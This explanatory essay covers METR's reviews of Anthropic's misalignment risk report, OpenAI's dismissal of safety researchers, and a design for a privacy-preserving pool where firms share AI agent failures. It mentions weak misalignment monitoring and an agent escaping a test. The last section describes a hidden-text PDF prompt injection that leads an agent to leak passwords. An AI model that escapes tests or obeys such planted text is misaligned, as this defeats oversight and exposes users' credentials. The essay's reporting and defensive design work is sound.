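In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The public version had redactions, but METR's reviewers read the internal one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently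 ruling out misalignment".

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rivals know from the review that the monitoring had a weakness, but without the examples they cannot check whether their own monitors share it.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. But a veto can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, and if Anthropic had used it, the public might not have learned that the review existed.

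The terms were better for readers in November, when METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

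### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even if a company agrees to an outside review, its employees have to decide what they can tell the reviewer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reasons.

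The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' joint letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

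Nobody has published the messages or the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an employee can breach a reasonable rule while trying to help an investigation. But the researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who is unsure whether a detail is sensitive now has a personal reason to withhold it, even if the company would benefit from sharing it.

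Companies can reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which records the reviewer may see and which employees may discuss them. But reviewers often discover what they need to ask only after they have started. If every new question needs a lawyer's approval, the review will take longer and some questions may go unanswered.

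## How a shared pool of model failures could be built

In 2025 Ezell and colleagues found no secure, standardised system for reporting AI incidents that involve sensitive data. Most of the parts for such a system already exist. In one possible design, developers and deployers keep their own traces and send a neutral host a short coded record of each failure. The host compares the records, gives members the combined counts and puts firms with the same fault in touch. The record would use fields from two existing schemes. The access rules would come from aviation and computer security, and the counting methods from cryptography and statistics. The combination, deadlines and example figures below are illustrative, and no pool has yet tried this design.

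### What each record contains

The Agent Incident Registry is a useful starting point because it already codes agent failures in fixed fields. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a source link and a supporting quotation. One curator assigned the codes and a reviewer checked them all. The reviewer could see the curator's choices, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree. A shared pool would need to test this, because every firm would code its own failures.

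Public sources also leave gaps that firms could fill. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source did not establish whether a safeguard had worked, and the registry could not record the level of tool access for any of the 487.

FLARE-AI is a reporting form for people who find flaws in AI systems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing forms, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for a model's name, although developers also need to know its version and whether the person used it through a website, an API or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

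FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail, so the FLARE-AI form requires about six fields and offers up to 30. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and one submission can go to several developers and databases. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

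The table applies a combined record to the lamp case.

| Field | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact version the shop used on the day | FLARE-AI |
| Surrounding software | The shop's order-lookup tool and its version | Extends both schemes |
| Task type | Customer support, returns | Adapted from the registry's types of agent |
| Failure code | Confident answer after a failed lookup | New code; both schemes use coded categories |
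| Severity | Small loss to one customer | The registry separates real from demonstrated harm; FLARE-AI separates harm to a person from harm to society |
| Detection | Customer complaint, followed by a search of the logs | Both schemes, but without the amount of checking |
| Number of runs | 1,000 runs with a failed lookup that month | New; FLARE-AI asks only roughly how common a flaw is |
| Repair status | Lookup tool repaired, model unchanged | The registry |

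The host also has to recognise when two records describe the same fault. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained software to match new reports to incidents in a public database, using 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. Giving the software the full description as well as the title improved its ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. But all the reports of an incident described the same public event, such as a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray, so they often shared names and places. Two deployers reporting the same fault would describe different events in different words. Software could suggest matches for the pool, but an analyst would have to confirm them.

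### Recording how hard each firm looked

If two firms each make a million runs in a month, the one that searches its logs more thoroughly will report more failures, even if its product is better.

| | Thorough firm | Lax firm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs checked | 50% | 10% |
| Share of failures the check catches | 80% | 50% |
| Failures found | 160 | 40 |
| Estimated failures | 400 | 800 |

The thorough firm reports four times as many failures but has half as many. The estimates in the last row come from a simple correction:

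Estimated failures = failures found ÷ (share of runs checked × share of failures caught)

A firm knows how many runs it checked but not how many failures it missed. The host could measure this by sending all members the same 200 test traces, some with known failures, to check in their usual way. The correction also assumes that firms choose which runs to check at random. If the lax firm checked only its riskiest runs, the estimate of 800 would be too high. Failures that surface through complaints need a separate count because they weren't found by sampling.

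How failures are discovered also affects how serious the collection looks. In the registry, actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. Adding more researchers' reports to a pool would therefore make its failures look milder, even if the failures occurring in real-world use had not changed.

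### Three levels of access

Gekker and colleagues recommend tiered access for sharing AI security incidents. FLARE-AI already sends developers full technical details, while public databases receive less. A shared pool of model failures could use three levels of access.

| Level | Who may see it | What they see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | All members | Their own figures, and totals from at least three firms | No attempt to work out another member's share |
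| Coded cases | Named safety staff at member firms | The record, without the contributor's name | Use only to find and repair failures |
| Traces | The model's developer and firms with the same fault | A redacted trace, or a test that reproduces the failure | Embargo until a repair or a deadline |

Removing the contributor's name from a record does not hide the developer, because the record also states the model version. Rival developers could see a code in place of the version, while the model's own developer and its deployers see the real one. Likewise, the developer and deployers of a version could see its failure rate, but rival developers would see only total failure counts across several developers' models.

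Traces would stay with the firm that recorded them until another firm needed one. This would keep the most sensitive data out of a central store, but the firm might delete a trace before anyone asks for it. Members could agree to keep the trace behind each coded case for a year, if their customers' contracts and privacy law allow it.

Members would also have to search their own logs for each urgent case and tell the host within 14 days what they found.

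### Running a query at each firm

A federated query lets the host count failures without collecting the logs. The host might ask how many runs of a certain model version had a failed lookup in November, and in how many of those the agent answered without mentioning the failure. Staff at each firm inspect the query, run it on their own logs and send back two numbers, such as 1,000 and 40. The conversations and customers' names never leave the firm. The airlines' ASIAS programme used a similar arrangement in its early years.

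An ordinary search can find failed lookups, but recognising a misleading answer takes judgement. The host could give each firm an AI judge with fixed instructions to run on its own computers. Every firm would then apply the same detection method without handing over its traces. Security teams might hesitate to run outside software on customers' data, so they would need to inspect the software and block its internet access.

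Counts can still reveal information about a person. Suppose the host asks a hospital how many of its letters contained a wrong dose, then asks again, leaving out patients with clotting disorders. If the answers are 12 and 11, the host has learned that one of the letters with a wrong dose was about a patient with a clotting disorder. A firm can refuse to answer when a count is small or when two queries differ by only a few people. The host also sees each firm's figures, which some members may not want.

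### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the host learn a total without seeing any firm's count. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One firm adds it to its count and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the host adds up the masked counts. Bonawitz and colleagues published the first practical version in 2017, according to *DisAgg* (2026).

Suppose firms A, B and C have found 120, 45 and 3 failures. A and B share the mask 700, A and C share 250, and B and C share 410. The firms count from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0, so −245 becomes 755.

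| Firm | True count | Masks | Number sent to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +700 +250 | 70 |
| B | 45 | −700 +410 | 755 |
| C | 3 | −250 −410 | 343 |
| Total | 168 | 0 | 1,168, which becomes 168 |

The host learns that there were 168 failures. From C's 343 alone, it cannot tell whether C found 3 failures or 300.

If C's message fails to arrive, the host has 70 + 755 = 825, which is wrong because the masks A and B share with C have not cancelled. A and B can reveal those two masks, which total 660, and the host subtracts them to get 165, the correct total for A and B. But if C's message, 343, then arrives late, the host can use the same masks to work out that C found 3. The usual solution, described in *LightSecAgg* (2021), is for each participant to add another private mask, which the others help remove only if that participant's message arrives in time.

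Firms can also defeat the scheme by working together. A and B could subtract their own counts from 168 and learn C's. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) reports that the protocol can withstand D dropouts and T colluding participants as long as there are more than D + T participants in total. A pool of ten firms that allowed for three dropouts could therefore withstand up to six colluders. The six colluders could still subtract their own counts from the exact total to get the combined count of the other four, which masking cannot prevent. The computation becomes a burden with thousands of participants but would be trivial for ten firms with 45 pairs of masks.

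A firm could lie, which is the greater weakness for a failure pool. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that masking lets an attacker submit false values that are hard to detect, because nobody else sees the individual inputs. If A reported 12 failures instead of 120, the host would get 60 and have no reason to doubt it. An auditor would have to visit a few firms each year and compare their submissions with their logs.

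### Differential privacy

An exact total can expose a single case when someone already knows the others. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to published figures. A method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

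*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses the same guarantee as a limit on how well someone can guess whether a record is in the data. A false alarm is a guess that an absent record is present, and a miss is the reverse. The false-alarm rate plus e^ε times the miss rate must be at least 1, and the same holds with the two rates swapped. At ε = 0.5, someone who makes both errors equally often guesses wrong at least 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

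For a count, the host can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. Its scale is:

Scale = sensitivity ÷ ε

Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the result. Adding one failure changes a count by 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 0.5 the Laplace noise has a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The noise's standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

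| True count | Range of 95% of published figures | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 114 to 126 | 2% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 94% |

The noise hardly affects the count of 120, but it makes the count of 3 useless. A true count of three has an 11% chance of appearing as zero or less, and a true count of zero has the same chance of appearing as three or more.

Hiding a whole firm's contribution takes far more noise than hiding a single case. If one firm could contribute up to 200 failures, the sensitivity would be 200 and the standard deviation about 566, more than three times the total of 168 in the earlier example. A pool could instead use secure aggregation to conceal each firm's share and use differential privacy only for individual cases. If one patient could appear in five failures, hiding that patient would require a sensitivity of 5.

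Repeated queries also weaken the guarantee. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 each can add up to ε = 5, and a guesser might then be wrong less than 1% of the time. The host would have to set a yearly limit on total ε and stop answering queries once members had reached it.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. But NIST says a lack of standards can make it harder to use well, for example when a software vendor promises that nobody can ever be re-identified. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives organisations a consistent way to assess such promises. Members of a pool would need to know at least the value of ε, whether the guarantee protects a record, a person or a firm, and how many queries it covers.

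### Which failures need case review

Statistics suit frequent failures that firms already know how to recognise, such as failed lookups, wrong return periods and repeated payments. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is less than a tenth of the count once the count exceeds about 28. Above that level, the host can track whether a new model version has made the failure more or less common.

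People need to review rare and severe failures case by case. An agent escaping from a test matters even if it happens only once, and adding noise to the count would hide it. New kinds of failure also need case review, because the host cannot write a query for something nobody has described. The coded cases would supply those descriptions, and queries could then measure how common each failure is.

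### Who could host the pool

A host needs firms' trust, legal protection for their records, steady funding and some way to make reluctant members contribute. None of the likely candidates has all four.

| Host | Trust | Legal cover | Funding | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | High among members, lower among deployers with no vote | Contract, plus the 2015 Act for cyber threats | Members | Can expel a member |
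| ISAC | Familiar to security teams | The same | Usually members | Can expel a member |
| Standards body | Depends on who writes its rules | Contract, unless a law recognises it | Mostly industry | Could withhold accreditation |
| Government agency | Firms may fear penalties | Strong if a statute protects reports | Taxes | Strong if a statute grants it |
| Independent non-profit | High if it sells no competing product and cannot punish | Contract, or a statute when it works for an agency | Government, grants or fees | None of its own |
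| Insurers | Customers may fear higher premiums | US law allows insurers to pool claims data, but courts can still demand records | Premiums | Can make reporting a condition of cover |

An independent non-profit looks like the best choice to hold the records, as MITRE does for airlines and carmakers. It could leave it to others to press companies to join. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer outside the pool, an insurer could ask for membership, or a legislature could require it.

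Insurers have the strongest financial motive to prevent failures, because they pay for some of the losses. Trout and colleagues want them to build a shared AI incident database from public reports, claims and customers' private data. Their main precedent is in anaesthesia, where malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong and recommend safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted those practices. The death rate fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues call the project a major cause of the fall, though the figures don't show how much was due to better equipment and training.

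The same report on AI insurance also gives good reasons to doubt that insurers will share their claims data, which they treat as a competitive advantage. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. US law already lets insurers pool claims data, so the main obstacle is commercial. Some insurers have even helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data will become outdated too quickly to be worth keeping private, but a few months' lead could still help an insurer set better prices. They also accept that developers probably won't disclose embarrassing near misses unless a law makes them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

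An insurer would also miss most ordinary failures. The customer who threw away her lamp has no reason to contact the shop's insurer, and a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches does not lead to a claim. It would be better for insurers to contribute to a pool than to host one.

Expert opinion gives only limited support for building a new institution. The information-sharing entry in Gekker and colleagues' ranking combines three proposals that the experts scored separately.

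| Proposal | Importance, from −10 to 100 | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A shared body or system, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Common protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The entry ranked second in importance because of the proposal for government intelligence, while the shared body alone ranked seventh. Common protocols scored about seven times as high as a shared body on cost-effectiveness, which divides importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. This favours agreeing on a record format before creating an organisation to collect the records. The scores are rough because they come from a workshop where 14 people rated importance and 7 others rated effort. The experts were also considering security threats, so they may have given little thought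 to wrong return periods.

### Three failures in the pool

Suppose the shop and a bicycle-hire company use the same model version. The shop finds 40 confident wrong answers in 1,000 runs where a lookup failed, and the hire company finds 6 in 150. On its own, the hire company might have dismissed six odd answers, but its rate is 4%, the same as the shop's. An analyst at the host sees that the two records probably describe the same fault. The host cannot publish a total with only two firms involved, so it treats the matter as a case.

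The host then queries other deployers of that model version. A travel agency reports no such answers in 900 runs with a failed lookup, where a 4% rate would have produced about 36. According to the field for surrounding software, the shop and the hire company use the same connector, which turns an error into an empty result, while the travel agency's software reports the failed lookup to the model. This suggests that the connector is the cause. Neither the developer nor any of the three companies could have worked this out alone, but the host can now warn everyone who uses the connector, including firms with other models.

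The Rotterdam hospital's dosing error is harder to anonymise because it is rare and easy to recognise. The hospital could submit it as a coded case of an outdated value, and the host would leave out the country, the disorder and the exact date. If the hospital were the only one in the pool using that model version, the host would also have to hide the version from everyone except the developer.

Other hospitals could then search their own letters for old values. The Rotterdam hospital could send the developer its test, with an invented patient, instead of the trace. If the agent made the same mistake, the developer could start fixing it. If it did not, the cause might be a detail the hospital had removed, and the developer would need to examine the real trace under the hospital's supervision.

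The last case is a weakness that nobody has fixed. A developer discovers that hidden text in a PDF can make its agent send out passwords. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, but sending them all the file would increase the risk of a leak. The host could run the file against each member's model itself and tell only the developers whose models failed. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, telling 3 firms instead of 20 cuts the chance of a leak from 33% to 6%.

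Deployers need a warning before the repair is ready, but they don't need the file. The host could advise them to keep agents that open outside documents away from stored passwords. It would publish a general description of the weakness after 30 days if the developers had not repaired their models, or sooner if attackers were already using it. Even a vague warning might help an attacker guess the method, but delaying it would leave deployers exposed for longer.

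The host would also become a target, because a break-in could give an attacker working attacks on several companies' models. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a pool has to keep some cases to compare them. The host could store the attack files on computers with no internet connection and delete each one once the developer fixes the weakness, though an attacker could still steal files before then.
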